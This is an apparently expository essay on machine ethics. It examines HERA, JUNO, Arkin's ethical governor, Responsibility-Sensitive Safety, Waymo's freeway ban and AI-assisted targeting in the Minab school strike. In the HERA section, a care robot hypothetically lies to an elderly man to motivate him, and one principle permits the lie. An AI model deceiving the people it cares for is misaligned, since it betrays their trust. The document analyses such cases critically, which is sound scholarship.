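A checker that only blocks actions also cannot choose an action when every option breaks a rule. ETHAN was built for that situation and picks the least bad plan. A blocked agent does nothing, which is usually safe if it is drafting emails but may not be if it has moved half of a hospital's patient records to a new system and needs to break a rule to finish.

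## Ethical judgments published without a test or proof

Some researchers publish a program that judges actions and illustrate it with a few examples, without a test or proof. HERA, a software library with the same double-effect rules as the smart home that would not evacuate, was first published this way. So was the ethical governor, a program designed to stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. Tolmeijer and colleagues list HERA's evaluation as "none" and the governor's as example scenarios.

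### How HERA represents a choice

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) argue that a robot should use several ethical principles instead of one. They expect more people to accept an action if several principles permit it. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate or ask a person.

Before HERA can judge a situation, someone has to describe it as a causal agency model. The model lists the available actions, their possible consequences, and an equation for what causes each consequence. It also records what the agent intends by each action and assigns whole-number values to actions and consequences. Every fact in the model is either true or false, and no chain of causes can loop back on itself.

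In one of the paper's examples, a care robot has to motivate the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat well. Nothing has worked, so the robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The model looks like this:

```
robot lies --> false belief --> motivation --> exercise --> health
                   (-1)                                      (+5)
```

Ill health has a value of −5, and Mr. Smith's health is the only consequence the robot intends.

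HERA identifies causes with a but-for test. One fact caused another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. The program switches the first fact off and recalculates whatever depends on it. Without the false belief, Mr. Smith has no motivation, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy, so the false belief is a cause of his health. (As printed, the definition leaves all other facts unchanged when one is switched off, so nothing could ever cause anything else. The lying example makes the intended meaning clear.)

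### One lie under three principles

The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value. Lying totals −1 + 5 = 4. Not lying totals −5, assuming that the absence of a false belief is worth nothing, so the robot must lie.

The Pareto principle, from economics, forbids an action only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lying is better for Mr. Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so the robot may lie but doesn't have to.

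HERA's version of double effect has five conditions, and the lie meets four of them. In this model, lying is not bad in itself, the robot intends a good consequence, it intends no bad one, and the good outweighs the bad. The lie fails the fifth condition because the false belief is bad and is also the means to Mr. Smith's health, so the principle forbids it.

| Principle | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
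| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The paper's table marks refraining from lying as "not applicable" because refraining causes nothing in the model, but the paper's text calls it permissible. Applied literally, the five conditions make it impermissible. They require the agent to intend a good consequence, and in HERA an agent can intend only consequences that its action influences. Refraining influences nothing, so it fails this requirement, and the robot has no permitted option.

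The verdicts also depend heavily on the value the modeler gives the false belief. If that value is 0 instead of −1, the lie has no bad consequence. Double effect then permits it, and the Pareto principle forbids telling the truth, because lying is better in one respect and worse in none. The utilitarian verdict is less sensitive and would reverse only if the false belief were worse than −10.

Another of the paper's dilemmas shows how much the verdicts depend on the equations. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. All three principles permit this. Lindner and colleagues explain the double-effect verdict by saying that the throw isn't a but-for cause of the man's death, since he would have drowned anyway. By that reasoning, shooting a passenger on a plane that is about to crash doesn't cause the passenger's death.

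The formula doesn't need this explanation. In the model, the throw saves the others and the death contributes nothing, so the death isn't a means. But a modeler could describe the footbridge case the same way, with the push stopping the trolley and the death as a side effect. HERA would then permit the push, which is the standard example of what double effect forbids.

### What the paper offers instead of an evaluation

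Lindner and colleagues say they evaluate HERA "by example", so the label "none" seems too strict, and "example scenarios" would fit better by the survey's own definitions. HERA does contain a model checker, but uses it to produce the verdicts. The checker determines whether a principle's formula is true of the situation someone has described, not whether the description or the formula is right.

A second set of examples deals with a robot that doesn't know what people value. It can either kill three people or bake them a cake. It starts with four equally likely possibilities, since cakes may be good or bad and so may deaths. The robot observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise a good thing as a bad one, and four times as likely to condemn a bad thing as a good one. After both observations, it assigns a 64% probability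 to cakes being good and deaths being bad.

| Principle | Belief that killing is permitted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50% | 20% |
| Double effect | 50% | 20% |
| Pareto | 75% | 36% |

The arithmetic is correct, and Lindner and colleagues note that the three principles now agree in favoring the cake. The Pareto figure is still alarming. If cakes and deaths are both bad, each option avoids a harm that the other causes, so neither is better in every respect. The Pareto principle therefore permits both, because it cannot account for three deaths being worse than a cake.

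Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave conflicting verdicts in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult. They also built IMMANUEL, a robot with a head and upper body, which explains HERA's verdicts aloud. In earlier experiments, talking to it helped some people become aware of their own moral views. This supports using the robot as a discussion partner, but it is little evidence that the verdicts are sound, since people can also learn from disagreeing with a poor one.

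The definitions may be the most useful substitute for an evaluation. The paper prints the equations and values, so any reader can recompute the verdicts and find problems like the one with refraining. Readers can also run the program. Slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* direct students to the library's code on GitHub for a hands-on session.

### JUNO: HERA inside a verified agent

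A HERA model describes a single situation, but the values in it may need to change during the day. For instance, people want to see in the evening but don't need to when they are asleep. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues put HERA's reasoner inside a BDI agent called JUNO that updates the model as circumstances change. Bentzen and Lindner had also helped create HERA.

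JUNO has a default model and a list of contexts, each with a condition and some changes to make when the condition holds. In one example, being able to see is worth 10 by default and 0 at night. In every cycle, the agent collects facts from its surroundings, works out which contexts apply, makes their changes to the default model and passes the result to HERA. It then carries out one of the actions that HERA permits, or does nothing if HERA permits none.

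The team built two versions for a smart home, one utilitarian and one that follows Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. In HERA, this rule means that an action may use someone as a means only if one of its goals also benefits that person.

Suppose noisy children are disturbing a parent, and the home could quiet them by switching on a games console. The utilitarian home switches it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian home switches it on only for the wrapping, because the children benefit from the presents. Their enjoyment of the console doesn't count, because it isn't the goal in either case.

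Dennis and colleagues then used model checking to prove one property of both versions:

□(B(fire) → ♦D(evacuate))

The diamond means "eventually" and D means that the agent attempts the action. So whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The checker covered every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. The way JUNO works also ensures that the agent never performs an action that HERA has judged impermissible, except for doing nothing.

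The proof doesn't cover double effect, the principle that kept the earlier smart home from evacuating people. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists that home's values, which include −1 for the lights and −1 for people leaving the house. People get to safety by leaving, so leaving, like the lights, was a bad means to a good end. JUNO's fire context resets the value of leaving to 0, which would remove one of the two obstacles, but Dennis and colleagues don't report checking an agent that uses double effect.

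The Kantian result also depends on more than Kant's rule, which can only veto actions. With that rule alone, the home would be as likely to evacuate everyone on a quiet evening as to turn on the lights. The team therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions, so both versions rely on someone having given safety a high value, such as the 50 in one of the paper's examples.

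If a user later changes the values, someone has to run the check again. Dennis and colleagues see rechecking as a main use of the method, because nobody can safely find out by trial and error whether the home would still evacuate.

The property sets no deadline and requires only an attempt, so a home that announced an evacuation but left the stairs dark could satisfy it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will detect the fire. Dennis and colleagues add that their method assumes someone can encode people's values correctly. They ask who gets consulted about those values, who is left out, and when society's values should override the user's.

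HERA's history is a reason to publish an idea before anyone has evaluated it, since the later team could build on a reasoner that was already documented. But the proof about fires doesn't make HERA's earlier verdicts on lying or the boat any more reliable.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed the ethical governor with funding from the US Army. They named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the parts that carry them out, and it checks every proposed use of lethal force.

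The governor's rules, called constraints, come from two sources. Those based on the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Those based on the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may or must use force on a particular mission, go into short-term memory. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and includes a plain-language description and a logical formula. The formula for one prohibition is:

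target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

If both parts are true, the robot may not attack. The full check has four steps:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition may apply.
3. At least one obligation must require force.
4. The expected collateral damage must be acceptable.

If the attack fails any step, the governor suppresses it. If a constraint ruled the attack out, the governor also reports which one, so that the robot or its commander can plan something else. The third step makes the design more cautious than a list of forbidden actions, because the robot holds its fire in any situation the rules don't mention.

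For the fourth step, the governor needs figures for each weapon. The prototype used invented ones, including these for an attack on a small convoy:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| 500-pound bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It searches for release positions that would destroy the target without violating a prohibition, and picks the one that would cause the least harm. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The limit allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, and even a high amount at level 5. If the harm is above the limit, the governor tries the next weapon.

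### Two demonstrations

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone. They programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the zone where the mission allows attacks, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppresses the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The governor finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and damage neither building. It permits the attack, although anyone in the taxi might die.

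The scenarios show that the parts of the program work together. A constraint can block an attack, and the search can move a bomb away from a hospital. The scenarios don't show how often the governor would be right, because the team describes only two cases in detail and had no independent set of answers to compare the results with. The simulation also supplied facts that a real drone would have to work out, such as who was a soldier and what each building was. The team states that accurate identification of targets is a major assumption of the research.

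According to the table, a Hellfire missile would not have endangered anyone more than 20 feet from the convoy, and the drone carried four. If each had an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Some commanders would accept those odds to spare the people in the taxi. The governor never compares this option with the weapon it selects, because it stops at the first weapon whose collateral damage is within the limit. The order in which it tries the weapons therefore contains an ethical judgment that isn't written into any constraint.

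### Criticisms and Arkin's replies

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor cannot itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier and depends entirely on information from systems that nobody has built yet. Sharkey, a professor of robotics who wants a ban on robots that choose their own targets, adds that no definition of "civilian" is precise enough to program. One relevant treaty defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant.

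Sharkey also distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy one is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage, and the US military already has software for this. The hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies an attack at all. If 200 children are in a school near the target, better aim might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50, but someone still has to decide whether to fire.

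People settle the hard problem before the governor runs. They decide that a convoy is a level 2 target and that level 2 justifies a low amount of collateral damage, and the program looks up the result. A commander who could see the street might judge differently, for example because destroying this convoy would gain little or would turn the local population against the army.

A third complaint, from Sharkey, is that calling a robot "ethical" or "humane" leads people to credit it with abilities it lacks. If a court makes a negligent care home install a thermostat that keeps residents warm, nobody calls the thermostat ethical. The comparison is a little unfair, because the governor represents rules from the laws of war and can report which one an attack would break. It is therefore an explicit ethical agent by Moor's criterion. But Sharkey is right that the important moral decisions belong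 to the people who wrote the rules and set the limits.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) criticizes the word "governor", arguing that the comparison with Watt's device hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but an army that wants to win a battle may have reasons to weaken a governor that keeps blocking attacks. The prototype allows for something like this, because each constraint can be turned on or off, partly so that operators can override it.

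In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes much of the technical criticism. Arkin describes the governor as a proof of concept tested in simulation and "far from" something an army could use, and expects target recognition to take considerable time and effort to solve. But Arkin points out that declaring something impossible doesn't make it so, and sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving the problem.

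Arkin's main argument is that critics should compare robots with human soldiers. Soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear and frustration, and under stress they ignore information that contradicts what they expect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. If robots in narrow, well-defined situations obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilian lives, even if they were far from perfect. Arkin therefore considers a ban premature and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin also welcomes alternatives, such as programs that advise soldiers on ethics.

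*Robots and respect* agrees that confining such weapons to narrow settings could make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. But it objects that "better than soldiers typically do" is essentially a consequentialist standard, which many people reject. Someone who believes attackers owe a duty to each civilian could say that a lower death toll doesn't excuse firing a weapon that can't recognize civilians.

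Even if one accepts Arkin's standard, the demonstrations don't show that the governor meets it. Showing that would require error rates for both the robot and soldiers in similar situations, and two simulated scenarios provide neither. Arkin's evidence about soldiers shows room for improvement, but not that this design would achieve it.

### When is a worked example enough?

In both a test and a worked example, researchers give a program a case and report the output, but the program can fail only in a test. For a test, someone settles the right answers beforehand, preferably without having seen the program's answers, and the researchers count the cases it gets wrong. The people who built the program usually choose the case for a worked example themselves, describe it and decide whether the result looks right.

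Researchers could turn the governor's demonstration into a test by describing a hundred simulated attacks to military lawyers and asking which ones were lawful. They would then run the governor on the same attacks and count the unlawful ones it allowed and the lawful ones it blocked. Giving the same cases to soldiers under time pressure would provide some evidence on Arkin's claim about human performance. Researchers could test HERA by asking philosophers who know the principle of double effect what it implies for a set of new dilemmas, without showing them HERA's verdicts. This could reveal a problem like the one with the boat, without requiring anyone to agree that double effect is the right principle.

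Whether examples are enough depends on what the researchers claim. Lindner and colleagues wanted to show that three ethical principles can share one format and still reach different verdicts. A single dilemma is enough to prove that, and the lie to Mr. Smith is a good one. The difficulty of establishing right answers in ethics is a weaker reason for publishing the governor without a test or proof, because the governor must follow legal rules.

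Broader claims need more evidence. Lindner and colleagues suggest that more people will accept an action if several principles permit it, which only a study of people could confirm. The claim that a governor keeps a robot within the laws of war covers every attack the robot might consider, so two successes give it little support. A single failure is enough to refute a general claim, so researchers learn more from examples chosen to make a system fail than from examples chosen to explain its design.

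How much evidence a system needs also depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Someone who hears a bad verdict from HERA in a conversation about lying can disagree with it, but if the governor wrongly permits an attack, people die before anyone can review the decision. Evidence that is adequate for a research paper would therefore be far too weak for a weapon.

This kind of program can be tested. Arkin told Robohub about an "intervening" version of the governor for health care, and Tolmeijer and colleagues list a program from that line of work, which mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, as tested with non-experts. Outsiders may never learn what further evidence exists for the military version. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Department of Defense planned to use the design, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a finished project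 and "get little or no feedback".

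## Machines that make no ethical judgment

The ethical governor checks each proposed attack against rules from the laws of war. Most machines that could hurt someone make no comparable check. Their designers decide in advance what the machines may do, which makes them implicit ethical agents in Moor's terms.

An airliner's autopilot combines four ways of doing this. It has a restricted task, such as holding the altitude the pilot has chosen. It measures the difference between the actual and chosen altitudes, moves the control surfaces to reduce it, and measures again. It also has fixed limits, such as a maximum angle of bank, and a safe default, which is to switch itself off and sound an alarm if its sensors disagree. A person decides where the aircraft goes and can take over at any time. The program doesn't represent passengers or harm. If the pilot chooses an altitude lower than the mountain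 ahead, a simple autopilot will hold it, and the crew must rely on a separate alarm to warn them of the ground.

A default that is usually safe can still lead to harm. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A driverless car has no driver to hand control to, so its usual default is to slow down or stop, but a stopped car can be in the way. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that officials in San Francisco grew angry because robotaxis from Waymo, which grew out of Google, repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles.

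### A following distance with a proof

Some limits are precise enough for a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three work at Mobileye, which develops driving technology. They start from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and reduce it to five rules for drivers:

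1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate how much distance a car needs in the worst case they consider reasonable. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be speeding up, and then brakes less hard. The minimum distance is:

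d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the ones here are only for illustration. Both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 meters per second squared.

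1. While responding, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 meters and reaches 31 meters per second.
2. It then needs 31² / (2 × 5) = 96.1 meters to stop.
3. The front car stops within 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 meters.
4. The minimum distance is 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 meters.

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead uses the same argument repeatedly. The car sets off with a safe gap and can't hit the car ahead until the gap has fallen below the minimum. At the moment it does, the gap is still just long enough for the car to respond and brake. The car must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not start until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too short, so the proof covers a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for cars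 driving toward each other.

The car compares a distance with a number, without any reference to ethics, and the proof shows that this comparison is enough to prevent one kind of harm.

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop 11.25 meters sooner, and a car following at 55.1 meters could hit it. The formula also assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car can be relied on to brake. If a car that reliably brakes at 8 m/s² follows a heavy truck that manages only 5, with everything else as above, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, although the car needs about 3 meters.

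A cautious regulator could assume that the car in front might stop instantly. The minimum distance in the example would then double to about 111 meters, and traffic would hardly flow. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to accept so that traffic can move. People make that ethical judgment when they choose B, long before the car is on the road.

RSS is also designed to avoid conflicts between rules, whereas the ETHAN aircraft resolves them by ranking its rules. An RSS car calculates how much it may accelerate for each nearby car, then obeys the strictest limit. RSS has no rule requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car could then have to accelerate and brake at once. The fifth rule avoids conflict in a similar way. It doesn't require a car to swerve away from five pedestrians if it would hit a sixth, because that would cause another accident.

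### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's record is the best evidence of how driverless cars do in practice, though it is not a test of RSS, which is Mobileye's design. Waymo describes its cars' driving in terms of safety and reliability, not ethical reasoning. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025).

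The company has an obvious interest in these figures, and the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are chosen. But such a large gap over so many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On November 5, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions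 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered closed work zones, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, says he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up.

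The ban is consistent with Waymo's injury figures. The state based its decision on the danger to workers, which those figures don't measure. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count, even if workers had to jump out of the way.

The 270 million miles are probably also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, at first for selected passengers, and the analysis ended during the pause that began in May. Before the launch, Waymo tested the cars with employees for more than a year. It also ran simulations and staged events on private tracks, such as speeding motorcyclists and cars flipping over. A Waymo engineering director told reporters at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so the company knew about the kinds of problems that led to the ban a year later.

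None of these incidents involved an ethical dilemma, since everyone agrees that a car should stay out of a closed work zone. The June recall concerned software that failed to recognize closures, and ethical reasoning doesn't correct that failure. Keeping the following distance from the proof wouldn't help either, because all three cars on Route 101 could have kept it while driving among the workers.

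### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, helps people choose and plan attacks. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system then classifies targets and recommends weapons, while Anthropic's language model Claude ranks the targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

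None of the software in these accounts decides whether a strike is ethically acceptable. The program that drafts legal justifications comes closest, but it writes one for every strike, and to judge strikes it would have to be able to conclude that one was unjustified.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and some other counts are higher. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), a preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible, contradicting President Trump's earlier claim.

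The school had once been inside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade. Former officials told Albergotti that the base was probably on a target list that the military had built up over decades. Military lawyers examine this list, and reviewers check targets again in the last day or two before a strike. Reports based largely on unnamed officials describe several failures:

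- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.
- The Pentagon's software for preparing targets displayed warnings that intelligence was out of date, and officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three people who spoke to CNN.
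- The order for an overwhelming assault left little time to check targets, and some staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* takes this from a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation.

Officially, people made the decision. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The New Indian Express finds no evidence in the reporting that an AI system chose to attack a school.

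People still disagree about whether the software contributed. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it isn't responsible for supplying the data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Albergotti's sources also blamed people and old data. Both statements fit what the officials told Bloomberg. Maven may have worked as built while its users believed it made a check that it didn't.

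The reports that staff ignored the software's warnings are harder to reconcile with the reports that staff wrongly relied on it to warn them. If staff ignored a warning, the software did give one. Both reports could still be true of different people or different programs.

The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but Newsweek reported in late November that they were still unpublished. An outside general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held it, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

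Ethical rules in the software would probably not have saved the school. A program like the ethical governor can forbid an attack on a school only if its data list a school there, and the main database listed a military base. A simpler limit might have worked better, such as blocking any target whose images nobody had checked in the past year. After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. Such tools need no ethical theory, but they are only advisory if staff can dismiss their results, as staff reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings.

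Leaving the decision to a person also works only if the person has time to make it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Each target got more than 86 seconds of attention, because many teams worked in parallel and reviewers had checked many targets in advance. But Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon program that produced Maven, warned Albergotti about the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

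### The case against moral machines

Some critics think machines should only ever follow set limits and defaults and leave ethical decisions to humans. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons researchers give for building machines with moral reasoning and reject them all.

They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates from a caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely. Lives depend on the result, but the phone operator decides what to do, so Corti needs no morals of its own. A therapy dog in a nursing home doesn't need morals either, though someone has to train it to be safe.

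Many researchers say that moral reasoning would keep robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we already know how to make dangerous products safer. Elevator doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and we keep chainsaws out of daycare centers. Others say that robots are becoming too complex for designers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that designers can restrict where such robots work. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's moves, but this was harmless because the program could only play the board game Go.

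Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, since that would require a standard of moral truth to compare them with. Even if machines were better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

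One of their examples weakens their argument. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape her violent partner by car, but a built-in breath test keeps the car from starting. They use this to show how hard it is for a machine to prevent its own misuse. But the breath test is a fixed limit without moral reasoning, the kind of safety feature they recommend elsewhere. It puts her in danger because its designers didn't foresee her situation. Moral reasoning might not help either, because the car would need information about why she was leaving, but a button that overrides the lock and calls the police might help.

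### Replies to the critics

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe. They argue that some other machines need moral judgment, because safety isn't enough in three kinds of case:

- Doing nothing would let someone come to harm, as when a person falls into a river.
- The machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot nurse might when there is too little medicine for everyone.
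- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

They add that a person can't always make the decision instead. In an emergency, a car has no time to wait for someone to decide whom it should avoid.

The first kind of case is the least convincing, because a machine can, without any moral reasoning, prevent harm that would follow from doing nothing. A fire sprinkler does this, and a rescue drone could do it by flying to anyone it detected in the water.

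In the second kind, nobody has time to decide during the emergency, but the designers could decide beforehand. They could have the car brake in its lane whenever it can't avoid everyone. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas favors a similar solution in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, which collects separate replies from eight contributors. Rosas would have cars do what the law requires in such dilemmas, without moral reasoning of their own. But a fixed rule will sometimes have terrible results. For example, a car that always braked in its lane might kill several people when swerving would have injured one.

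Systems of the third kind, which make no ethical judgment, provide the strongest argument for building moral judgment into machines. Suppose a robot reminds a patient three times to take a medicine and then calls a nurse. This rule treats a skipped vitamin pill like a missed dose of insulin. The designers could add a rule for each medicine, then rules for patients who are confused or have good reasons to refuse. Eventually they would have written down how to weigh health against autonomy, which is what an explicit ethical agent represents.

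Fixed limits and moral judgment can also work together. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, describes a powered wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before a collision. Safety always comes first, and moral reasoning applies only to the choices that remain. Anderson and Anderson give an example that makes this order less attractive. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push the child over to prevent the child from running in front of a car. A robot with a fixed rule against pushing children would let the child run.

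The other contributors also disagree with one another. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, worries that a machine with only safety features will do nothing in a situation its designers didn't foresee. The philosopher Fabio Fossa sees three options for driverless cars: ban them, build them without moral sensitivity or build them with it. He prefers the last. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable, but thought a halt to commercial development premature because the only such machines in 2019 were a few laboratory prototypes. Commercial language models now answer moral questions, so a broad version of the moratorium would mean withdrawing products people already use.

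### What outcome records can show

A record like Waymo's can show whether machines without ethical judgment injure fewer people than humans doing the same work. This involves counting injuries and comparing them fairly, without requiring agreement about ethical theory.

Deaths are harder to measure because they are rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles. A car with the same risk would still have a 37% chance of getting through its first million hours without a fatal accident. Showing that a car was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and Waymo's analysis covered less than 1% of that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the car's planning software means starting the testing again. That seems too strict, since a small change doesn't make all earlier experience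 irrelevant. But a move to freeways is a good reason not to rely on the old average.

Outcome records are even less informative about conflicts that nobody foresaw. Suppose that once every billion miles, on average, a car has to choose whom to endanger. There is about a 76% chance that this never happened in Waymo's 270 million miles. If it did happen, the record would probably show one more injury crash, whichever person the car hit. Nobody could tell from the total whether the car had picked the lesser harm or just braked. A low total also doesn't show what the car would do in the next conflict, which might be of a different kind.

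The public doesn't even have a total for Maven. Minab is a single case, and nobody outside the military can calculate how often strikes go wrong with or without the software. A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths, because automation also makes more strikes possible, as Albergotti points out. If software halved the errors per strike but tripled the number of strikes, there would be 50% more errors.
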